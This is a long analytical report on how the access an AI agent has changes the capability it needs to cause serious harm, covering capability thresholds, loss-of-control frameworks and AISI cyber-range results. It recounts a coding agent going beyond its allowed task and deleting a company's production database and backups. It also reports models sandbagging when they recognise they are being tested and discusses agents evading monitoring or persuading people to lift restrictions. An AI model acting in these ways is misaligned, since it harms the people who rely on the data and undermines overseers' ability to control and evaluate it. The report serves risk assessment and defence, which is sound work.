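# How an AI's access changes the capability it needs to cause serious harm

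## Capability thresholds and why access matters

AI companies test new models for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a weapon. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or stops deployment. The threshold describes the model's ability, but the damage a model can do also depends on which systems it can reach, what it is allowed to do there, and who trusts it.

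Suppose an attacker with no authorised access wants to destroy a company's production data, the live records on which the business runs, along with the backups. It must learn about the target, get into the network, stay there, gain permission to change or delete data, find the data and backups, and avoid detection long enough to finish. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. The catalogue has fifteen stages, from reconnaissance to "impact", where the damage happens. It had fourteen until April 2026, when MITRE split the stage for avoiding defences in two (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Not every attack passes through all of them, but an outsider who wants to destroy data usually has to get through several.

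An AI model that administers the company's servers would only need to carry out the last step on that list, the deletion itself. It already has a working login and the right to delete data, it knows where the backups are, and nobody is surprised to see it change things.

Something close to this happened to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, founder Jer Crane says that an AI coding tool deleted the company's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to Railway, its cloud provider. The tool was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with its login. It then used an access token that was meant for a narrow purpose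 but, Techzine reported, had broad permissions on Railway's infrastructure. Crane blamed that set-up more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data.

Nobody broke into PocketOS. Claude Opus 4.6 was a strong model, so the case does not show how weak a model could have done the same damage. But making one call to a cloud provider is a small task for any model that can use such a service.

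### From a harm to a threshold

Developers use capability thresholds because they can measure a capability before release but can count harms only afterwards. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, the leading companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from "a model or system" would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) start from that promise and try to put the companies' different thresholds on one scale. For misuse, such as cyberattacks, they calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage caused by each success.

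The Seoul promise is strictly about risk, and a capability threshold is a proxy for that risk. The threshold marks the level of capability at which the risk would become too high, given some assumption about who uses the model and with what access. A threshold set on the assumption that the model helps an outsider may be wrong for a model that already has inside access.

A capability threshold works as a conditional promise that a developer will take specified measures if a model reaches a given level of capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call these promises "if-then commitments" and count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve safety policies it compared.

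To apply a threshold, a developer has testers give the model tools, time and tasks that resemble parts of the harm, and record how far it gets. The testers then judge whether the result is clearly below the threshold, at it, or too close to tell. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy under which the company could keep its standard safeguards only for a model "sufficiently below" the relevant thresholds. The chief executive and a designated officer made the final decision. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, but developers still need a margin because it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. Bengio and colleagues describe how several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because the developers' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices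 make biological weapons.

Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. Models now regularly recognise that they are being tested, and in some experiments they scored worse than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected until a model is in use.

### Words for access

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with little human oversight, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a company's own software. To act on a system, it usually needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves a right of access. Each credential has permissions, the actions its holder may take, such as reading a file or deleting a database. These permissions can go beyond the credential's purpose. At PocketOS, for example, the token was for a narrow job but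 had broad permissions.

Security engineers try to prevent that with the rule of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task needs. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers both users and processes that act on their behalf, so the rule applies directly to AI agents.

Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a system than one started with. According to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, intruders often enter with low rights and look around, but need higher ones to reach their goal. They typically get them by exploiting weaknesses or configuration mistakes in the system. An agent with modest rights might need to escalate, but one with administrator rights would not. It is not always clear whether an agent has raised its access or only used what it had. The PocketOS agent, for example, went well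 outside its task, but the token it used already had permission to delete.

An insider is a person or an AI with authorised access to the target, and an outsider is one without it. Someone who logs in with a stolen password is still an outsider. Official definitions do not fully agree on whether an insider can be a machine. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as a person, though the harm may be unintentional. NIST's *insider* entry covers "an entity inside the security perimeter", which could be software, but only if the entity uses its access in an unapproved way. Here, an insider may be a human or an AI, and need not misuse that access.

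Security practitioners also have not settled whether AI agents count as insider threats. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, but SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that the guide's material on AI covers only the use of AI to deceive employees. In the same article, Rex Booth, the head of information security at the identity-security company SailPoint, argued that AI agents inside a company now count as insider threats too.

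### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Whether an agent causes a given harm depends on its capability, its inclination, and its opportunity. Bengio and colleagues use this division for scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In these scenarios, the system must have sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do so. The division also works for smaller harms.

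Capability is what a model can do when it tries, given tools and time. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system is capable of something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". An occasional lucky success is therefore not enough, and a model that refuses a task may still be capable of it.

Propensity is how likely a model is to do something it is able to do. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, gives the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that usually declined to write harmful material. Users who got around its safeguards showed that it was able to. At PocketOS, the propensity at issue was a tendency, without malice, to guess and continue where a careful engineer would have stopped to ask.

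Opportunity is what the agent's position supplies: the reachable systems, the permissions, the trust. It is easy to confuse with capability, since people say of the same model that it "can" delete a database on Monday and "cannot" on Tuesday, after somebody has revoked its token. Sharkey and colleagues deal with this by splitting capability:

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any resources and channels at all.
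- Contextual capabilities are what it could do now, with the access it has.
- Reachable capabilities include, in addition, whatever it could do after obtaining further access from its present position.

Their example of a reachable capability is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to an online calculator.

Giving an AI system more access expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a system's access partly determines how close it comes to the limit of its abilities. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to widen a system's access, even if the model has not changed.

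This report focuses on capability from here on, partly because that is what thresholds are about and partly because it is hard to vouch for a model's propensity in advance. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its own aims go wrong. Under this proposal, good behaviour doesn't affect whether a model is classed as highly dangerous. It becomes relevant later, when a developer has to show that a dangerous model is safe to deploy.

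### The claim, and the doubts about it

Shevlane and colleagues looked at the model first and its setting second because, they argued, a sufficiently dangerous model could pose risks even in a seemingly harmless domain. The reverse claim also needs testing, that a model of modest ability could be dangerous in a sufficiently powerful position. Access can replace skill, so a model with more access needs less capability to cause a given harm.

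*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that identical models can pose different risks, and that restricting access may limit the consequences of a failure without any change to the model. It describes the potential for harm as a combination of capability, autonomy and access. This does not establish that more access can make up for less capability, since both may be necessary without one being a substitute for the other.

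The arithmetic of an attack suggests why they might trade. Anterola and colleagues model an attack in which every stage must succeed, so that the chance of success is a product:

$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Each $p$ is the chance of getting through one stage, given success in all the earlier ones. Authorised access sets some of these factors to one. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack has six equally hard stages and the attacker wants a 50% chance of completing it. An outsider needs about an 89% chance of success at each stage. An agent whose access already gets it through four stages needs about 71% at each of the remaining two, and an agent with one stage left needs 50%.

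The stages of a real attack are not equally hard, and how much access helps depends on which ones are hard. If getting in is hard and the final act is easy, as with deleting a database, access removes the need for nearly all the skill. If the final act is hard, say because it takes rare knowledge of some industrial machine, access helps much less. The number of attempts also matters. An outsider can try a thousand companies and succeed at one, while an AI agent with inside access may work in a single company, or may have copies working in thousands.

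The weak claim that access by itself never makes a harm harder to cause is close to true by definition, because extra access adds options and an agent can ignore those it does not need. The open questions are how far access lowers the required capability and whether the things that come with access raise it again.

Surveillance can raise the capability an insider needs to cause harm. Companies log what employees do, require a second person's approval for risky changes, and can record every action of an AI agent. An agent that needs little skill to delete the data might need a great deal to do it unseen or to finish before somebody steps in, although a deletion that takes nine seconds leaves little time to step in. Detection is also hard, even with logs. Booth told SecureWorld that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from an honest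 mistake or a hijacked account. Booth's company sells tools for managing such accounts, but the difficulty is real, since an insider's harmful act may look much like ordinary work.

Harm can also be undone. PC Gamer wrote that the PocketOS story had a happy ending because Railway stepped in to help, though the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. If "the loss of the data" means a 30-hour disruption, one call was enough. If it means permanent loss, the agent would have had to destroy every copy, including any the cloud provider kept where the agent had no access, and that could take more access, more skill or both.

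The strongest objection is that outsiders can steal access. If a stolen password gives an attacker the same access as an insider, and passwords are easy to steal, then the insider's advantage is small and a threshold designed for outsiders may be enough for insiders too. The security company Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. It reports that 79% of the attacks began with a compromised identity. Verizon's annual study of data breaches seems to conflict with this finding. For incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, exploited software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in, for the first time in the study's 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026) gives the shares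 as 31% for software flaws and 13% for stolen credentials.

Verizon's study covers breaches of all kinds, while Sophos's covers only ransomware. Sophos also appears to use "identity" broadly. Its breakdown of causes lists malicious email at 26%, phishing at 24%, compromised credentials at 23% and brute-force attacks at 6%, which add up to exactly 79%. Compromised credentials alone are less than a third of that total. Verizon's 13% covers only the first recorded step of a breach. Credential abuse occurs at some point in 39% of breaches, according to Passwork, a company that sells password-management software. Theft of access is therefore common by either count. But a share of incidents doesn't measure how much skill each theft took or how often attackers tried and failed, and a stolen login may carry far fewer permissions than an administrator's.

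## Describing the harm and the agent's position

Judging how capable a model must be to cause a harm requires first describing the harm and the position from which the model would act. A usable description of the harm covers what the victim loses, how much of it, and whether anyone can recover it.

### How large a harm, and can anyone undo it?

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, offers one legal yardstick. In AGORA's copy of California SB 53 (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

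- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, harm from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Developers' duties under the law are based on this definition.

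The law's definition of "property" includes intangible property, so data destroyed by an agent with inside access could count. But the law does not define "cyberattack", and it is unclear whether an agent that deletes data with a valid login has committed one. If the agent acted against its instructions, the clause about evading control might fit better. The damage must also come from a single incident. A thousand agents that each destroyed $2 million of data at a different company would cause $2 billion of damage, possibly without any one incident coming near the limit.

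The figure of 50 people was a political choice. The definition in an earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, with the same $1 billion alternative.

The US Department of Homeland Security used different loss thresholds in 2011, when it led an effort to identify threats large enough to become national-level events. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes these thresholds. Earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure qualified if they caused direct losses above $100 million, but a cyberattack on data had to cost at least $1 billion.

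Stix and colleagues adjusted the $1 billion figure for inflation, to about $1.4 billion, and used it to sort cases in which people lose control of an AI system. "Deviations" fall below the line, doing some harm but being easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control falls above it, doing great damage and being hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to price. Eight were bounded and four were strict. One was a blackout that left between 5% and 15% of US and EU electricity demand unmet for three months. They estimated its damage at about $2.26 trillion by multiplying the missing power by $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour.

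They apply the term "deviation" to a 2025 incident in which an AI coding tool deleted a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The PocketOS incident would presumably count as one too. The incidents researchers can study are therefore much smaller than the harms most thresholds are meant to prevent.

Expressing all harm in dollars makes scenarios comparable, but the result depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life. Stix and colleagues use $50,000 per death, which puts a pandemic that kills 25% to 35% of humanity at $100 trillion to $140 trillion. At that value, 50 deaths would come to $2.5 million. SB 53 sets alternative thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Treating those thresholds as equivalent gives roughly $20 million per person. It is safer to state deaths and dollars separately, as the law does.

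The description also needs a separate entry for whether anyone can undo the harm. Stix and colleagues rate scenarios for "persistence", meaning how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to interrupt damage already under way. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which does not stand the fallen ones back up. A deletion that takes nine seconds scores very low on persistence but may still be irreversible. Their chart also uses the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity, so it contains no separate measurement of persistence.

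*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 study of coding agents inside an AI company, defines loss of control as losing the reliable ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious loss. The time limit is useful because a change can be reversible but not soon enough to prevent harm. For example, a hospital might need four days to restore its records from a backup but be able to treat patients safely without them for only one.

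### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

To describe an agent's position, Stix and colleagues look at its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions.

The deployment context is the environment an agent works in and the job it does there. An AI system that transcribes old military documents and one that helps select targets may both work for the same army, but only the targeting system is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. In such a context, people can reasonably expect a malfunction to have severe effects, even if it is no more likely than elsewhere. The surroundings are also so complex, and leave so little time to respond, that one failure is likely to set off others.

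Their initial list of high-stakes environments covers critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They drew the first two from the scenarios they reviewed and added the third partly because of concern that AI systems could speed up AI development very sharply, with serious consequences. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

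Cascading failures need attention in ordinary contexts too. Stix and colleagues ask deployers to work out which other systems, AI or not, a malfunction could spread to, and to have testers probe those connections. Deployers should then check whether narrower access would stop the spread, and whether any single affordance or permission would turn an ordinary context into a high-stakes one. For example, a hospital help-desk agent could become high-stakes if it were allowed to reset the passwords of the staff who run the patient records.

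An agent's affordances are the means its environment provides for acting on the world, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. Stix and colleagues take the concept from Sharkey and colleagues, who wanted something more precise than the usual distinction between a model in training and a model in use. A model in training can already have dangerous access, such as to the open internet. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a system's affordances depend on how widely it is distributed, which tools and interfaces it has, whether it is connected to the outside world during training, and what guardrails limit it.

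The Playbook covers authorisation under a separate heading, "permissions". An agent may be able to read a social media site but have no permission to post. It may also have permission to post but be unable to use it until somebody connects the agent to the site.

At PocketOS, the agent's token allowed much more than its task required. A good description therefore records both what an agent's credentials allow and what its owner has told it to do. An instruction not to delete anything affects the agent's propensity to delete, but does not reduce its opportunity if the token still allows deletion.

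Stix and colleagues consider an agent that manages someone's email. At first it can use the mail system, the internet, the calendar and all the user's files, and it may read, send and delete messages and download attachments. They find that it does not need the internet, since the user can supply the necessary information. It also does not need permission to delete messages, since archiving them clears an inbox just as well. They then suggest limiting the agent to one folder of files, showing it only whether the user is free or busy, and having the user approve each message before the agent sends it.

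The model is the same before and after the changes, but the harms within its reach are different. At the start, it could permanently delete the user's correspondence with an ordinary command. Afterward, it would first have to obtain a permission it lacks, or persuade the user to grant it.

Reviewing every affordance this way takes a lot of work, and *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* proposes a way to choose where to start. A defence or intelligence agency first tests a model on questions that resemble the agency's real work. For each wrong answer, it then identifies the affordances and permissions that would let the model do damage by acting on that answer. Finally, it restricts those affordances and permissions while leaving the model able to take the correct action. The paper illustrates the method with a single question about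 classifying secret documents, so it is more a demonstration than a test of whether the method prevents harm.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, uses a similar division into criticality, access and permissions. Access corresponds to affordances, and permissions mean the same in both works. Criticality is the importance of the systems or processes that the AI deals with. It is somewhat narrower than deployment context because it does not separately record the agent's job, so an archive agent and a targeting agent on the same military network might get the same criticality rating.

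The agreement between the two works is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio and colleagues cite the Playbook as their source for the three factors. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) named two key requirements for loss of control: that an AI system has the necessary capabilities and that it uses them to undermine control. The 2026 edition added opportunity as a third.

### Five positions

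The table below applies these ideas to a single harm, the permanent destruction of a company's production data and backups. The entries describe typical cases, but real permissions vary widely between companies.

| Position | Already supplied | Still to be gained |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with nothing | Public information about the company; the attacker's own tools | Initial access, knowledge of the network, rights to delete data, the location of the backups, and enough time undetected |
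| Outsider with a stolen credential | A working login and its owner's permissions, until somebody revokes it | Any further login check, knowledge of the network, usually higher rights, the backups, and a way to pass for the owner |
| Agent with an ordinary employee's access | A legitimate login, internal documents, everyday tools, and colleagues who expect to see it at work | Rights over production data and backups, and a way past logs and approvals |
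| Agent with administrator rights | Rights to change and delete production data, knowledge of the systems, and usually access to some backups | Any copies held out of its reach, any second person's approval, and enough time before somebody steps in |
| Agent in an AI company's research systems | Research code, the ability to run programs on large computing clusters, and often a part in building or testing other models | Rights over the company's business data and backups, which research may not require, and a way past review |

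A thief with a stolen credential can have the same permissions as an employee but is in a different position, because the thief has to learn what the employee already knows and loses access when somebody changes the password. An outsider with a stolen administrator login, however, is close to the fourth row. "Stolen credential" is therefore too broad a label unless the description also states whose credential it is.

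The research agent looks fairly weak in the table because the table is about business data. If the harm were the corruption of a safety test, the agent might already have everything it needs except a way past the reviewers, and some companies may have few reviewers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists dangerous conditions for such agents, including permissions beyond what the task requires, AI-written work that goes into use without an effective independent check, agents that work faster than overseers can detect and intervene, and tests that the model under evaluation can influence. A description of the agent's position needs to cover all of these conditions, because a list of permissions would miss most of them.

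The description should cover the agent's memory too. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that whoever deploys an agent also decides whether it starts each task fresh or carries information across sessions and users. An agent that remembers last month's work may know where the backups are, while a copy without that memory would have to look for them, even with the same permissions.

### What the framework leaves out

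The obvious objection to the Playbook is that it barely covers how much capability matters. It describes two agents with the same job, affordances and permissions in much the same way, even if one can barely use a terminal and the other is an expert programmer. Someone setting a capability threshold mainly needs to know how much that difference matters.

Stix and colleagues deliberately set capability aside. They accept that a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be "intuitive and ideal", but argue that policymakers could not use one yet. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities an AI system would need to cause loss of control, what smaller skills make up each one, what level of each would be dangerous, or how to account for combinations. Companies' thresholds for AI research, for example, are hard to convert into one another. When *The Loss of Control Playbook* appeared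 in 2025, one of Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, while one of Google DeepMind's was that a model had substantially accelerated AI progress. Apollo Research's own summary of the Playbook presents the framework as a complement to work on capabilities, which it considers too immature to support systematic governance.

These are good reasons for a policymaker who wants to reduce risk now, since removing an unnecessary permission helps however capable the model turns out to be. They are less persuasive for narrower harms such as data destruction, where the necessary steps are much better understood than those of a global loss of control.

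Stix and colleagues cannot leave capability out entirely either, because anyone using their checklist has to judge what behaviour each affordance would unlock "given the AI system capabilities", and whether the system can manipulate people into granting it more access. They expect the framework to weaken as models improve, because a more capable system might persuade people to lift its restrictions or find a way around them, and because companies will want to give useful systems broader access.

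Two papers from late 2026 differ on how much an agent's position explains. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) treats loss of control as emerging only when a misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring occur together. On that view, a description of access alone cannot predict the outcome. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) supports the emphasis on position. In its experiment, loss of control occurred only when constraints were weakened and the agent could actually carry out an unsafe action. Under both conditions, the rate rose to 55%. Pressure to reach a goal only added to the effect. A follow-up across ten new kinds of work also produced substantial loss of control, and restoring the constraints eliminated the violations.

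That is good evidence that opportunity matters. But the experiment measured how often agents crossed a line they were able to cross, not how capable an agent has to be to cross it. Setting a threshold requires measuring that capability separately, for an agent in the position that the description sets out.

### Why a vague description spoils the rest

Suppose a company asks for an assessment of "an internal assistant with access to our cloud systems". A tester might assume that the agent has an ordinary employee's access and must get through three difficult stages to destroy the data. If the model has a 60% chance of getting through each stage, it has about a 22% chance of completing all three. But if the assistant's token already has administrator rights and only one stage remains, the chance is 60%. The tester would then have underestimated the risk by a factor of almost three, even if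 they had measured the model's skill perfectly.

The mistake then affects everything based on the description. The testers build a practice network with barriers that the real agent will never face. Someone comparing the agent to human insiders picks office clerks when the right comparison is system administrators. The company sets a threshold that is too high for the agent it has, and it doesn't notice when the agent's permissions grow because nobody wrote them down.

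A vague description of the harm causes a similar problem, because an outage like the one at PocketOS can take much less access and skill than destroying every copy of the data.

A better description of the same assistant might read as follows. The harm is the loss of every copy of the customer database, so that the company cannot restore it within seven days. The agent runs continuously and remembers earlier tasks. Its token can delete the live database and the daily backups without anyone's approval, but it cannot reach the weekly copy that another firm holds. An engineer reads the logs each morning. A tester can see from this description that deleting the live data and daily backups takes almost no skill, that destroying the weekly copy is the difficult part, and that the agent has up to a day before anybody notices.

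Companies are only beginning to write such records. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile" for each deployed agent, which a company would create, approve and keep up to date. It compares this process to taking on a new employee. The Forum calls the profile an early contribution to a standard.

Keeping the description up to date may be the hardest part. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* observes that agents choose tools, request permissions and delegate tasks in ways that nobody specified at deployment. Stix and colleagues propose repeating the review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, but an agent's access can change several times in an afternoon. If an agent can approve its own requests, or pass a task to another agent with wider rights, the description has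 to include the access it could gain that way from the start.

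## What an outside attacker must be able to do

An outsider who starts with no access has to get into the target's network and then move through it to reach the data. Much of the public evidence on how much of this AI models can do alone comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a multi-step attack.

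### How the ranges work

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company with about 20 computers on four subnets, or separate sections of the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attacker's goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach the database, the attacker must explore the network, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. The route has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. A second range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery.

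The model works without human help, using a simple agent program and standard security-testing tools. AISI limits how many tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, each run can use, mostly to 10 million or 100 million. A model cannot process that much text at once, so the program condenses earlier work during the run. AISI scores a model by the average number of steps it completes, usually over five to fifteen runs, and also counts the runs that reach the end.

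### From two steps to the whole attack

AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None of them finished The Last Ones. The first model to do so was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. A newer version of Mythos Preview then doubled the number of completions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the range too, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

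The table shows results on The Last Ones, including one for Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps, of 32 | Runs that reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
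| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Using a standard 95% interval, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The newer Mythos Preview is probably better than the older one, but the completions alone are not enough to establish that. The rise from 1.7 steps to 22 is far too large to be chance, although the larger budget accounts for part of it.

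Opus 4.6 gained about six steps when its budget went from 10 million tokens to 100 million. Across the models in the paper, each multiplication of the budget added a similar number of steps, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needs no extra technical skill to get this improvement, only more money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. A test with a small budget can therefore miss ability that an attacker could easily afford.

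Cooling Tower was harder. The most recent models in the paper completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and none completed more than three. The first version of Mythos Preview could not finish it either. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial machinery. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

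AISI also gives models shorter tasks that test one skill at a time. Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt, though AISI estimates that each would take an expert more than eight hours. Yet even the newer version of Mythos Preview failed four times in ten on The Last Ones. Carrying a plan through dozens of steps seems to be a separate ability from being good at each kind of step. AISI notes that when a model stalls on a range, its score does not show which of these abilities it lacked. This makes range scores harder to use for an agent with inside access, which might need only the skill for one step.

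### How long would a human take?

AISI estimated in its paper that a human expert would need about 14 hours to complete The Last Ones. In its posts from April 2026 onward, it gives 20 hours without explaining the increase. The April post refers readers to the paper for a fuller description of the range. Both figures are estimates, so the range itself may not have changed.

Those hours are spread unevenly across the steps. The paper's best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but a human would need only about six of the 14 hours (43%) to do the same steps. The last ten would take a human about eight hours. If the extra six hours in the later estimate all belong to those last steps, the run covered only 30% of the human work. Step counts therefore overstate how close a partial attack came to success, and completed runs are a better basis for a threshold.

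### A model that anyone can download

Developers of closed models can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker's account. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where the developer can do neither. AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

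Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came out in July 2026. AISI tested it jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the strongest US models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reported.

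The joint evaluation also tested whether models could turn known flaws in a web browser into working attacks. The strongest models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 did once get through the entire company network in The Last Ones, which apparently requires less of that skill and more persistence in linking weaknesses that its designers deliberately left in it. A threshold defined by the hardest kind of hacking could therefore miss a model that can already take over a poorly secured company.

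### The position in December 2026

The Last Ones no longer distinguishes between the strongest models, and AISI has built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency. The hardest is Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through it. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

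GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which is still high for an attack on a hardened network. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

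Some conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that a member of the public would face when using the released model. No security team was watching the network, whereas a real company might have people watching. A mistake in the set-up also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Still, the models found ways through the network that AISI had not put there, which removes one of the main reasons for doubting earlier range results. The NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

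If the four-to-seven-month gap held, open-weight models would match this performance in 2027. AISI cautioned that the gap it measured did not predict whether open models would repeat even the jumps of April 2026.

### What the ranges leave out

In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, AISI gives the model initial access to the network, so the model does not have to find a company, choose a way in or trick an employee. It starts in a position close to that of an outsider who has just used a stolen password, and much better than that of an outsider with no access.

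Suppose a model finishes The Last Ones in 60% of runs but would get its first foothold in a similar company only 20% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole attack would then be 12%. The 20% is invented, and the ranges can't be used to estimate the real figure.

The two ranges are also easier to attack than many real networks. They have no defenders and lack the software companies use to detect and block intruders. A model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so it can try one thing after another, which might get a real attacker thrown out within minutes. The Last Ones also contains a deliberate path to the goal. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once somebody had gained access to the network.

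Researchers at the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab tried to supply some of the missing parts in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which includes websites through which an attacker can enter and defences on individual machines. The models they tested, which predate GPT-6, completed a fair share of the tasks and sometimes got past the defences. But they also overlooked hidden ways in, varied widely between runs, struggled with long sequences of steps after entry, and left warning signs when defences were active. An outsider therefore probably needed more capability in mid-2026 than The Last Ones suggested. It is hard to say how much more, and the GPT-6 models may have some of the capability that the tested models lacked.

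The same omissions affect estimates differently for an AI agent that works inside a company. If the agent has an employee's account, it doesn't matter that a range skips the step of gaining initial access. But the agent would also face the company's logs and approvals, which these ranges leave out.

### Real break-ins during tests

During developers' tests in 2026, AI models broke into real organisations. The models had no authorised access, so they had to find their own way in, a stage that The Last Ones omits.

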